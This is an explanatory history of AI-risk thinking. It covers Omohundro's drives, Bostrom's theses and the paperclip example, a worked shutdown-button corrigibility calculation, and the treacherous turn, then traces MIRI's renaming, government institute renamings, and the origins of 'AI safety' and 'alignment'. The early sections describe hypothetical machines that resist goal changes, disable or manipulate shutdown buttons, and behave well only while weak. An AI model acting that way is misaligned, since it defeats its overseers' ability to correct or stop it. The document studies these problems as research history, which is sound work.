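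The same reasoning leads a machine to protect its goal. If the owners plan to reprogram the chess machine to play draughts, it judges the plan by its current goal. It predicts that its future self would win no chess games and concludes that it should prevent the change. Omohundro allowed for exceptional cases in which a system would want to alter its own goals, for example if somebody offered it more of what it currently wants in exchange.

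Omohundro concluded that a machine with harmless goals can still do harm and that its designers must take care to prevent this, but he did not conclude that disaster was unavoidable. A drive is one consideration among others, and a machine whose goal also gave weight to obeying its owners might let them switch it off. The AI researcher Mark Waser was more optimistic. He argued in the same year that ethics attracts intelligent behaviour, so highly capable machines would tend towards it. Cooperation often benefits agents of similar strength because each can punish the others, but this is less reassuring when a machine is so much stronger than people that it has nothing to fear from them.

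### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separated the argument into two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph.) A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The argument has two premises:

1. Intelligence, in the sense Bostrom uses here, is skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end.
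2. That skill tells an agent how to reach a goal but does not give it a reason to adopt one goal instead of another.

A brilliant planner could therefore have a trivial or terrible goal. This contradicts Yudkowsky's initial belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is right and do it.

The second premise resembles the philosopher David Hume's view that reason alone cannot tell people what to want. Some philosophers reject it because they think that moral truths exist and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, tried to avoid this dispute in *General Purpose Intelligence* by defending the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, both as theoretical ideals and as physically possible machines. Even if understanding moral truths made many minds moral, engineers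 might still build one that understood them and was not moral.

Neither version shows that a bad goal is likely, because designers do not pick goals at random. The thesis removes one reason to think superintelligence will be safe, so anyone who still thinks so must explain how its makers will give it a good goal.

Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, generalises Omohundro's drives. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else, as people often want money for what it can buy. Bostrom argued that agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar instrumental goals if they are intelligent enough to see how those goals help. Staying in operation, keeping the same final goal and acquiring resources help with most projects. The thesis allows exceptions. A machine whose final goal was to be switched off by noon would have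 little reason to keep itself running.

The paperclip factory combines the two theses. Bostrom published the example in 2003, and it works as an argument with four premises:

1. The machine's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which orthogonality allows.
2. More material and more computing power would let it make more paperclips, and people who interfered would reduce the number, which is instrumental convergence.
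3. Nothing except paperclips counts for or against a plan.
4. The machine is capable enough to carry out its plans against human opposition.

Together the premises imply that the machine will take whatever it can use, including the material people need to live. The third explains why it needs no hostility to do so. The fourth, which is easy to overlook, concerns the machine's power rather than its goals. A weaker machine might make more paperclips by buying steel and obeying the law than by fighting, so the danger depends on how powerful machines become as well as on their goals.

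Nobody would deliberately give a powerful machine such a goal, but sensible instructions can fail in a similar way. Burden mentions a machine that is told to end world hunger and kills people when they become hungry. A superintelligence would understand that people did not mean this, but understanding an instruction is different from wanting to follow it as intended. Yudkowsky's problem of structure was about this difference.

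### The shut-down problem with numbers

These arguments made the worry more exact, but they did not give mathematicians a list of problems to solve. MIRI says that from about 2006 to 2012 it concentrated on building communities and fields of study. In October 2013, according to notes in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told the grant-maker that he still needed to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI, and to do so as quickly as possible, perhaps first on Facebook.

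In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a machine that maximises a fixed score will not let anyone tamper with the score. He wanted to design one that people could correct and that would stay correctable as it modified itself. The paper on corrigibility by Nate Soares and colleagues, who included Yudkowsky and Armstrong, reduced this problem to a single button that shuts the machine down.

This example, with invented numbers, shows why the obvious solutions fail. The machine gets 10 points for finishing its task. There is a 50% chance that its overseers will press the shutdown button before it finishes. The machine can leave the button alone, or it can give up 1 point to either disable the button or misbehave so badly that people have to press it. The designers choose how many points the machine gets for being shut down.

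| Points for shut-down | Leave the button alone | Disable the button | Force people to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | **9** | 4 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9 | **14** |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |

Each entry is the machine's average score under that plan, with the highest in each row in bold. With 5 points for shut-down, leaving the button alone gives an even chance of 10 or 5, an average of 7.5, so the machine does better by disabling it. With 15 points, it does better by making people press the button. At exactly 10, it gains nothing by interfering either way and leaves the button alone.

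The last row seems to solve the problem, but it creates two others. Suppose the button breaks and repairing it lowers the machine's score by 1 point. The machine scores 10 if it ignores the fault and 9 if it repairs the button, so it leaves the button broken. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to repair its safety measures, or at least tell its programmers when they break.

The other problem, which Burden describes, is that an indifferent machine has reason to take large risks, because the shut-down button insures it against failure. Suppose it can stake the whole task on a gamble with an even chance of 18 points or nothing, and it learns the result at once. Without the button, the gamble averages 9 points, so the machine takes the safe 10 points instead. With the button, it can respond to a loss by forcing a shut-down, which leaves it with 9 points after the penalty for misbehaving.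 The gamble now averages 13.5 points, so the machine takes it.

A variable shut-down reward can make the problem worse. Suppose the reward equals the machine's average score when nobody presses the button. If the machine gambles and forces a shut-down after every loss, it keeps running only when it wins. The reward then rises to 18, and the plan averages 17.5.

These cases show that an engineer cannot simply add a button to such a machine and expect it to cooperate. Soares and colleagues left the problem unsolved, but they did not prove that no scoring rule could work, and anyone who proposes a better one can test it against the same cases.

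### Machines that do not maximise anything

The calculation assumes that the machine maximises expected utility. For each plan, the machine multiplies the score of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the plan with the highest total. The main objection to this body of work is that real machines need not behave like that, since, as Burden points out, people do not obviously do so. Yudkowsky agreed about people, writing in 2004 that human psychology does not run on utility functions.

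One reply is based on consistency. Imagine a machine that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 for each swap to something it prefers. A trader could repeat the three swaps forever and take £3 each time round. Yudkowsky pointed out on a mailing list that John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had proved that any set of decisions obeying certain rules of consistency can be summarised as maximising expected utility. Because inconsistency loses money, Omohundro expected machines that improve themselves to remove it and approach rational economic behaviour.

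The theorem does not prove enough to support this reply, because it leaves open what the scores are about. For example, a simple program might alternate between printing A and B for ever. No fixed preference for one letter over the other explains its behaviour, but a score that rewards the whole sequence ABAB does. In that sense the program maximises utility, yet it will do nothing to stop anyone from unplugging it. The drives appear only when a machine's goals concern results in the world and it makes plans to bring them about, and consistency alone does not guarantee that.

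A better reply is that the argument does not need a perfect maximiser. People with very different ambitions try to stay alive and earn money, even though their decisions are often inconsistent. A machine that pursued goals only roughly as well as people do would have some reason to do the same. This suggests only a tendency to resist shut-down, which other motives could outweigh, rather than the definite prediction in the table.

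The way AI developers train a system does not determine how the finished system will make decisions either. Burden notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, typically teaches it to maximise expected reward. A system trained this way might plan to get reward, pursue something else that went along with reward during training, or just follow habits. So the objection is a good reason not to treat the shut-down arithmetic as a forecast, but it does not refute instrumental convergence.

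### Doubts about an explosion

Another dispute was about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson expected progress to be more gradual and spread across many projects, while Yudkowsky thought a single project might leave the others behind.

Mainstream AI researchers also considered the question. In 2008 and 2009, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, ran a panel on AI's long-term future. The society's president at the time, Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, set up the panel, which met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Its members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems.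 But they favoured more research on understanding and checking how complex systems behave, to reduce unexpected outcomes.

The panel is good evidence of what leading researchers thought at the time, and it explains why people working on Friendly AI felt they were outside the field. It is weaker evidence about the future because its members gave their opinion before 2012, when, as Burden recounts, faster computers made deep neural networks practical and AI began to improve much more quickly.

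Their scepticism also leaves much of the argument intact. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are not claims about how quickly machines improve, and the shut-down problem arises for any machine of the right kind. Speed matters because engineers can discover a bad goal in a weak machine and correct the next one if machines improve over decades, but have to get the goal right the first time if machines improve in a weekend.

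### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014. Burden describes it as bringing together the ideas of the previous decade, and much of it elaborates arguments that Bostrom, Omohundro and Yudkowsky had already published. It opens with a fable in which some sparrows decide to raise an owl as their servant. Only one asks whether they should learn to tame an owl before they bring home an egg, and the others answer that finding an egg will be hard enough.

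The most important contribution of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) to the vocabulary was "the control problem", or how a superintelligence's makers could control what it does. Bostrom compared it with a familiar problem in economics, in which an employer hires someone whose interests differ from the employer's. An employer can usually watch the worker, check the results and dismiss anyone who cheats, but these methods may fail if the worker is far cleverer than the employer.

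Bostrom sorted possible solutions into two groups. Capability control limits what the machine can do, for example by cutting it off from the internet or installing alarms that shut it down if it behaves suspiciously. Motivation selection shapes the machine's goals, and CEV is one such proposal. He saw capability control as at best a temporary measure, because the machine's makers would eventually want to use its abilities. This grouping made it easier to compare proposals that had been scattered across papers and mailing lists.

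He also named a problem with testing, the "treacherous turn". A machine with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off, and stops behaving well once it is strong enough. Good test results would then reveal little about a machine's real goals, since machines with good and bad goals would behave the same way. The argument applies only to machines that understand their situation and plan far ahead, so tests can still find faults in machines that lack either ability.

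The book reached people the earlier papers had not. It ranked seventeenth on *The New York Times* list of best-selling science books for August 2014. That month, the businessman Elon Musk said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended the book the following spring. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, wrote that year that it was the best thing he had read on AI risk.

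Reviewers were more cautious but mostly respectful. *The Economist* said that Bostrom had to spend much of the book on "speculations built upon plausible conjecture", but still found it valuable. *The Guardian* recalled that researchers had wrongly expected machines to overtake people in the 1960s, yet advised readers not to dismiss the possibility. Some of Bostrom's own colleagues considered nuclear war a greater threat.

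Praise from rich and famous readers shows how widely the idea had spread, but not whether the arguments were sound. Burden suggests that the publicity may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding. But the rapid progress of deep learning was also drawing attention to AI in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of that growth the book caused.

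## What the records of research organisations show about their names

### Losing the word "singularity"

The institute that Yudkowsky had founded dropped the word "singularity" from its name eighteen months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Its staff had used the word to mean an intelligence explosion, but Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) had made it popular in another sense, the ever faster progress of technology in general. The two ideas are separate, because machines could set off an intelligence explosion even if all other technology advanced at a steady pace.

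In June 2012 a member of the institute asked readers of LessWrong, a blog that Yudkowsky had started, to suggest other names for it. *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* (2012) opens with a story about a possible supporter who sent the institute's short summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether the people there were serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity", apparently read no further, and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's growth curves, which the summary did not mention. One reader replied that a prestigious academic had dismissed the institute just because of its name.

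The post offered four names: the Center for AI Safety, the I.J. Good Institute, Beneficial Architectures Research and A.I. Impacts Research. Several readers liked the Center for AI Safety because it described the work, though another thought that "safety" would remind newcomers of Hollywood films. One reader guessed that none of their friends outside LessWrong had heard of Good. "Beneficial Architectures" sounded like an effort to put up better buildings.

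Readers added dozens of their own suggestions, some of them jokes, such as the Center for Slightly Less Probable Extinction. The Center for Friendly Artificial Intelligence Research would have kept Yudkowsky's term, but critics objected that strangers would expect androids that make friends with people. Another reader wanted a general name about existential risk, so that outsiders would think the institute had compared many dangers before choosing AI. Another advised against mentioning safety or friendliness at all, and wanted a name that suggested advanced technical research and prestige, like that of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

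Other groups later used two of the four original names. AI Impacts is a forecasting project that the institute helped fund, and the Center for AI Safety is a separate non-profit that organised the statement on extinction risk in May 2023. It is unclear whether either group's founders took the name from this list.

The institute had already used the same method to name a spin-off that would teach clear thinking. *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!* said that the staff had no ideas worth mentioning, and a reader suggested the name the spin-off adopted, the Center for Applied Rationality. The institute was in less of a hurry to change its own name, which the June post predicted would almost certainly not change within a year.

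It changed seven months later because of a sale. Since 2006 the institute had run an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, where speakers talked about whatever new technology interested them. Kurzweil had helped to launch it and was the driving force behind Singularity University, which opened in 2008 to teach people about new technologies. *The Singularity Wars*, an essay by a supporter of the institute, describes the two organisations as having almost nothing in common except the word "Singularity". In December 2012 the university bought the Summit and, according to the essay, the "Singularity" brand.

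MIRI announced its new name on 30 January 2013. The institute explained that it had agreed to change its name as part of the sale, so that people would stop confusing it with the university. It then used market research to help choose a new one. Researchers told the institute that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also said that the name should be very general, because an organisation's activities can change. The institute added that "MIRI" was easy to spell and pronounce, and that it suited a shift towards more technical research.

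The institute needed a new name in early 2013 because it had sold the old one, and the new name contains neither "safety" nor "friendly" because of the researchers' unease. The announcement does not mention Kurzweil, but an organisation that has just sold a brand has little reason to say publicly that the brand was an embarrassment. The June post is better evidence of motive because it shows that some of the staff wanted to drop the word "Singularity" six months before the sale.

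The announcement also establishes the date of the name change. Burden wrongly gives 2012, as does the summary of *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, although the timeline's detailed entry has the right day. The sale probably caused the error, because the institute agreed to change its name in December 2012.

### The mission before and after

The announcement told supporters that the mission "remains the same", which was to ensure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". This was accurate, since the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) states the mission in the same words.

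The institute's more formal mission statements did change. The table follows the *Timeline*, which takes the earliest wording from tax returns. The table's last entry is the mission on MIRI's current website.

| Period | Name | Mission |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| From 2007 | Same | Develop safe, stable, self-modifying artificial general intelligence |
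| 2010–2012 | Same, usually shortened to Singularity Institute | Develop the theory and details of safe self-improving AI, support a research community, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
| From 2013 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research, public awareness and advice, and build such an intelligence "as necessary" |
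| 2026 | Same | Help prevent human extinction from superintelligence |

In 2000, the institute's whole mission was to build an AI. By 2013, building one was the last item on a list, to be done only if necessary. The institute revised its mission in the same year it changed its name, but it had been moving away from that goal for some time. Its 2011 plan gave three strategies, none of which involved writing an AI: solving open problems in the theory of Friendly AI, attracting people and money, and running the organisation better.

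The tax return in the first row is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky and his co-founders, the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, had in mind in July 2000. It gives the earliest formal mission, which already contains the word "Friendly" and so fits poorly with MIRI's account that it began as a race to build AI. But a charity files its return after the year has ended, and by then Yudkowsky was working on safety.

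Most of the change in the institute's work also came before the new name. In 2011 the Summit drew about 1,000 people and was starting to make a profit, and the plan treated it as a way to raise money and recruit researchers. The institute spun off its rationality training in 2012 and then sold the Summit. In November 2012, a month before the sale, it held a week-long mathematics workshop for four people, including Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. They worked on how a system can reason about its own reasoning without paradoxes like "this sentence is false". They found that some of these paradoxes disappear if the system assigns probabilities to statements instead of calling them true or false. MIRI's *March Newsletter* reported this result, the new name, and the departure of Michael Anissimov, who had handled much of the institute's publicity. When the new website opened, MIRI described the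 change as a move from "movement-building" to technical research.

### A change of mind under the same name

The institute kept its name when it later made its largest change of direction. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

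MIRI's leaders gave two reasons. They had lost most of their hope that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time, and the public had taken the danger more seriously than they expected. An article by Yudkowsky had been the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week. When MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader opened it by asking everyone present how likely they thought doomsday was. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was what MIRI did best and that officials needed stronger technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones.

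MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its first since July 2022, called this "a major shift in focus". The shift also showed in its budget. For 2026, MIRI (2025) planned to spend about $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, and much of that research was about governance, such as how an international halt might work. It still supported what it called a small amount of technical alignment research. In autumn 2026, MIRI still used the name it had chosen to appeal to technical researchers, though it was now running a news channel called AI StopWatch and collecting Chinese government statements on AI governance.

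The institute changed its name in 2013 without changing its public mission, and it kept the new name when it gave up hope in its main line of work between 2020 and 2024. Using the change of name to date the change of belief would therefore give a date at least seven years too early. A new name is much better evidence of the audience an organisation wants than of what it believes. The discussion in 2012 was almost entirely about how AI researchers, academics and other strangers would react, and the institute tested names on the people it hoped to hire. Their advice was also sound, because the name said so little about the work that the institute could keep it when the work changed.

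Organisations' records are less reliable about the past than about the time they were written. In its 2025 appeal for donations, MIRI described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on making smarter-than-human AI safe. That description omits the early race to build AI and the years of community-building, though MIRI's 2024 update includes both. A fundraising page has room for only a short history, and this one makes the later change of focus look like a single break after two decades of steady work.

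### What other groups put in their names

The two best-known British university groups left AI out of their names. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford kept its name from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. The closure is weak evidence about interest in the subject, since the institute blamed a long administrative dispute with the university's philosophy faculty, which had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020.

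Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk took its name from the philosophers' term. *The Singularity Wars* dates its foundation to early 2013, but a reader corrected this to mid-2012 and added that the centre still had no funding. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had been very sceptical of Vinge and Kurzweil. Existential risk also covers engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so Rees could publicly support the centre without endorsing a singularity, which would have been harder if its name had included "singularity".

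Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Its name describes a property the machine should have and does not refer to danger or superintelligence. This fits an argument Russell has often made to other computer scientists, that AI researchers should regard benefit to people as part of what AI means. He compares this to civil engineering, where building bridges that stay up is not treated as a speciality.

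OpenAI, by contrast, referred to superintelligence in the name of a team. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, whose name combined "superintelligence" and "alignment", under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the alignment work. I. J. Good had also hoped to learn from a superintelligent machine how to control it, but OpenAI planned to start with a weaker machine and test whether its work could be trusted.

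OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products. Sutskever soon co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence.

OpenAI used the announcement to recruit machine-learning researchers, and a grand name and a deadline suited that purpose. The name doesn't show how much support the team would get. Dropping it doesn't show that OpenAI had stopped expecting superintelligence either, because a company can reorganise its staff without changing its beliefs. The share of the promised computing power that the team received would be a better measure of OpenAI's commitment, if outsiders could see it.

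### Governments drop "safety"

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Each country renamed its institute within two years.

The British government renamed its institute first. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The government wanted the name to reflect a focus on crime and serious risks to national security, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, commit fraud and create images of child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

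Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, but this was only partly consistent with the rest of the announcement. Bias, which many people had considered part of AI safety, was now outside the institute's remit, while research on losing control of AI stayed inside it. In July 2025, five months after the name change, the institute launched a fund of about £15 million for AI alignment research. The change was therefore a greater loss for AI ethics than for the people worried about superintelligence, although a reader who saw only the word "security" might have guessed the opposite.

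The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute's new name would keep the word "safety". Five days later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced a name without that word, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If Axios was right about the earlier plan, officials removed the word at a late stage.

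Lutnick's reasons were more openly political than Kyle's. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", as CIO Dive reported, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But he also used national security to justify the new centre. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would look for harmful foreign influence through rival countries' AI systems. The word "demonstrable" matters for superintelligence because investigators can test whether a current model helps someone break into a computer, but cannot yet demonstrate what a superintelligence would do.

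Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name, while Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition with other countries.

MacKenzie has the better case on the centre's methods. The old institute had tested models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and voluntary agreements with developers are again among the tasks in the Commerce announcement, as listed by SSTI, an American non-profit concerned with innovation policy. The centre also stayed within NIST. Carvao is more convincing about its purpose, since Lutnick presented the centre as a service to industry and gave it foreign rivals to investigate. In 2026 the centre's notices on NIST's website covered both models from the Chinese company Z.ai and joint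 work with the British institute. Neither reading depends much on the name, since a government could have given the old institute the same instructions and kept "safety" in its title.

In late May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group set up under President Biden to help develop guidelines and standards. According to The National (2026), NIST explained that the renamed Artificial Intelligence Consortium had wider goals, including innovation and the adoption of AI. It would continue to work on measuring and evaluating AI, through six task groups.

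Then the centre itself changed its name, probably because of President Trump's "Super Intelligence" order in September. NIST's page about it is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| Date | Name of the US body | Status |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | In use until June 2025 |
| May 2025 | Center for AI Safety and Leadership | Reported by Axios, not adopted |
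| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Announced by the Commerce Department |
| June 2026 | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Proposed in a draft bill |
| By December 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Current name |

The centre kept its purpose when it took its newest name. In June 2025 NIST described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial "AI systems". The current page has almost the same sentence, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems". Nothing in it suggests that officials now regard the software they test as a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Some of NIST's notices still use the previous name. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a similar mixture of "AI" and "SI" on other departments'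 websites.

Draft legislation that the House Science Committee (2026) published in June would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST, restoring the abbreviation CAISI and replacing "standards" with "security". Giella reports that Trump's order covers only non-statutory documents, so it could not change a name that Congress had written into law.

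## What participants remember about "Friendly AI", "AI safety" and "alignment"

Nobody announced what researchers should call their subject. Most accounts of who introduced its names, and why, come from participants writing years later, often in online forums. Emails, drafts and paper titles from the time confirm some of these recollections and correct others. The first use of a phrase doesn't show when people adopted it as a name, because ordinary words such as "AI" and "safety" appear together long before the combination is treated as the name of a subject.

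### "Friendly AI"

No one else has a rival claim to Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI". In October 2000, three months after he founded the Singularity Institute, members of the Extropians' email list were discussing the idea under the subject line "'friendly AI' research". The writer Damien Broderick suggested there that mainstream AI researchers would find the idea premature, as if someone had asked the designers of a horse-drawn buggy for a windscreen that could survive the sound barrier, though he did not share this view. Yudkowsky (2000), in *'friendly AI' research*, compared this with an old argument that escaped nanotechnology was as unlikely as a car going wild and living off tree sap, to which he answered that he would start worrying on the day cars learned to reproduce.

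In the thread *'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky also complains about Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who had attended his talk on the subject. Minsky imagined the danger as a machine that is asked to solve Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, and wipes out humanity so that nobody can interfere. Yudkowsky thought this showed that Minsky had not got very far. Minsky's example resembles Bostrom's paperclip factory, which was published three years later.

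In the abstract of his 2001 book, Yudkowsky gave "Friendly" as a synonym for "benevolent". The name described only part of the work, because the book covered much more than benevolence, including how a machine could keep accepting corrections.

### Yampolskiy's claim to "AI safety"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says that he coined "AI safety". *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) dates this to 2010 and explains the phrase as short for "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering". (The co-author, an "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is evidently a joke.) He allows that somebody may have used the phrase informally before, and claims only the first use in a peer-reviewed publication and the credit for making it popular. A footnote adds that an article by M. Rodd had "Safe AI" in its title in 1995.

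Others repeat the claim without these qualifications. The University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* says that he "literally coined" the term. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025) also credits him, but traces the term to a paper he presented in Thessaloniki in 2011. The two dates are compatible if he thought of the phrase a year before presenting it.

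Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had already used the term "AI safety" in May 2003, while debating the Singularity Institute's guidelines by email. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which he sent to two mailing lists, argued that the institute had ignored politics. He said companies and governments would own the most powerful AIs and give them aims such as profit or military power, so only a public movement and government regulation could make the machines serve everyone. In that message he wrote about "safe AI". Yudkowsky disagreed, and two days after the critique Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that he had "never claimed that AI safety is a sure thing". He used "AI safety" twice more in that email without explaining it.

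Hibbard's email disproves the simple form of the claim, but he was only rephrasing "safe AI" as "AI safety", as any English speaker might, and not naming a field.

The subject, too, predates 2010. The medical computing researcher John Fox co-wrote *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications* (2000). In MIRI's interview *John Fox on AI safety* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, credits Fox with many years of work on "AI safety issues". Muehlhauser was applying a later label to the work, but engineers had long been studying how to use AI safely.

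Yampolskiy did propose the phrase as a name. In his 2011 paper, *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, he argued that trying to let machines make ethical decisions was a mistake. He called instead for "a new science of safety engineering" and challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe even while repeatedly improving themselves. The earlier uses don't undermine his claim to have been the first to propose the name in a peer-reviewed publication.

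Yampolskiy's claim to have popularized the phrase is harder to assess. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Muehlhauser and Hibbard discussed whether people should speed up "AI safety research" and slow down work on making AI more capable. Two months later, "the Center for AI Safety" was one of the new names suggested for the Singularity Institute. People there clearly knew the phrase soon after Yampolskiy's paper, but Hibbard had used it in an argument with their founder nine years before. When MIRI interviewed Yampolskiy, Muehlhauser used "AI safety" for the general problem and "AI safety engineering" for Yampolskiy's approach to it, which suggests he regarded only the longer phrase as Yampolskiy's own.

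### Did "safety" make the subject respectable?

David Krueger, an AI researcher who was a founding research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute, writes that people worried about existential risk adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 (*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, 2026). He sees this as an effort to make their concern legitimate by broadening it to include problems such as "making self-driving cars not crash". His example is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning.

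The year is too late for the first use of the phrase, but it matches the period when many groups adopted the phrase. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker cited eleven web pages to show that "AI safety" had become the accepted name. Four have dates in their addresses, ranging from August 2014 to October 2015. Others are about Elon Musk's funding of research projects and OpenAI's announcement of the "Concrete Problems" paper.

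Krueger's account of the motive has less support. He was close to the events, but he presents it as his own view and quotes nobody who admitted to it. The oldest of the four dated pages is some evidence for his account. In that post, MIRI (2014) quoted a discussion of unmanned military systems, according to which engineers could no longer test every state and input because there were too many. MIRI was founded to deal with superintelligence, but it was already presenting its work as an extension of ordinary engineering. It may have done so because the comparison was useful, not to gain respectability.

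Fearnley and Habli (2025) give the opposite history in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. They start from safety science, the discipline behind the standards for equipment such as car electronics, in which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They argue that the concept of safety has since grown to include social injustice, existential risk and milder harms to mental wellbeing. In Krueger's version, people who feared extinction widened their subject to include car crashes. Both accounts can be true, because they describe different groups of people who came to use the same word.

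Whatever the motive, the broad meaning of "AI safety" caught on. Krueger recalls that Yarin Gal, the British institute's other research director, described his field as AI safety but did not use the term "AI existential safety". By then, someone could work at the highest level of AI safety without identifying with the people who had adopted the term to describe a fear of extinction.

### Russell, MIRI and "alignment"

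The name "AI alignment" emerged within a few weeks in the autumn of 2014, and participants disagree about Stuart Russell's part in it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls that Russell suggested the term to the institute that year, before anyone was using it in public. A forum user remembers hearing from Yudkowsky that Russell had named "the value alignment problem". But another user who asked Russell at an event reported that he denied coining the name.

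The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) relied mainly on published texts. He traced the term to *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), an essay written for the website Edge in reply to a discussion of "the myth of AI". Russell argued that a machine's objective might not match human values, which are hard to pin down, and that researchers should build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He called this "the value alignment problem" without defining the phrase or saying where he had found it. Russell already knew the older term "Friendly AI", since the 2009 edition of his textbook mentions it and cites Yudkowsky.

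The best evidence comes from drafts of a research agenda that MIRI published that December and announced in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Bensinger later reported which words the drafts contained on two dates, one before the essay came out and one after.

| Date in 2014 | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Draft of MIRI's agenda | "Friendly AI" |
| 14 November | Russell's essay | "the value alignment problem" |
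| By 20 November | Draft of MIRI's agenda | "aligned AI" |
| 23 December | MIRI's published agenda | "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" |

These dates fit Bensinger's memory and davidad's reconstruction equally well. Russell may have suggested the word privately and then used it in his essay, or somebody at MIRI may have read the essay and changed the draft within six days. The drafts show that MIRI was still using the old name three weeks before the essay appeared. Bensinger seems to have looked the dates up, which makes them more reliable than his memory of a conversation, though outsiders still depend on his report of the drafts' wording. He added that MIRI had earlier used phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", so it had used the word as an ordinary description before adopting it as a name.

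Russell's reported denial is compatible with Bensinger's account, because a person can recommend a term that somebody else invented. But it contradicts the remark the other user remembered from Yudkowsky. The denial and the remark are both second-hand, but the denial is more believable because other researchers had put the words together twelve years earlier.

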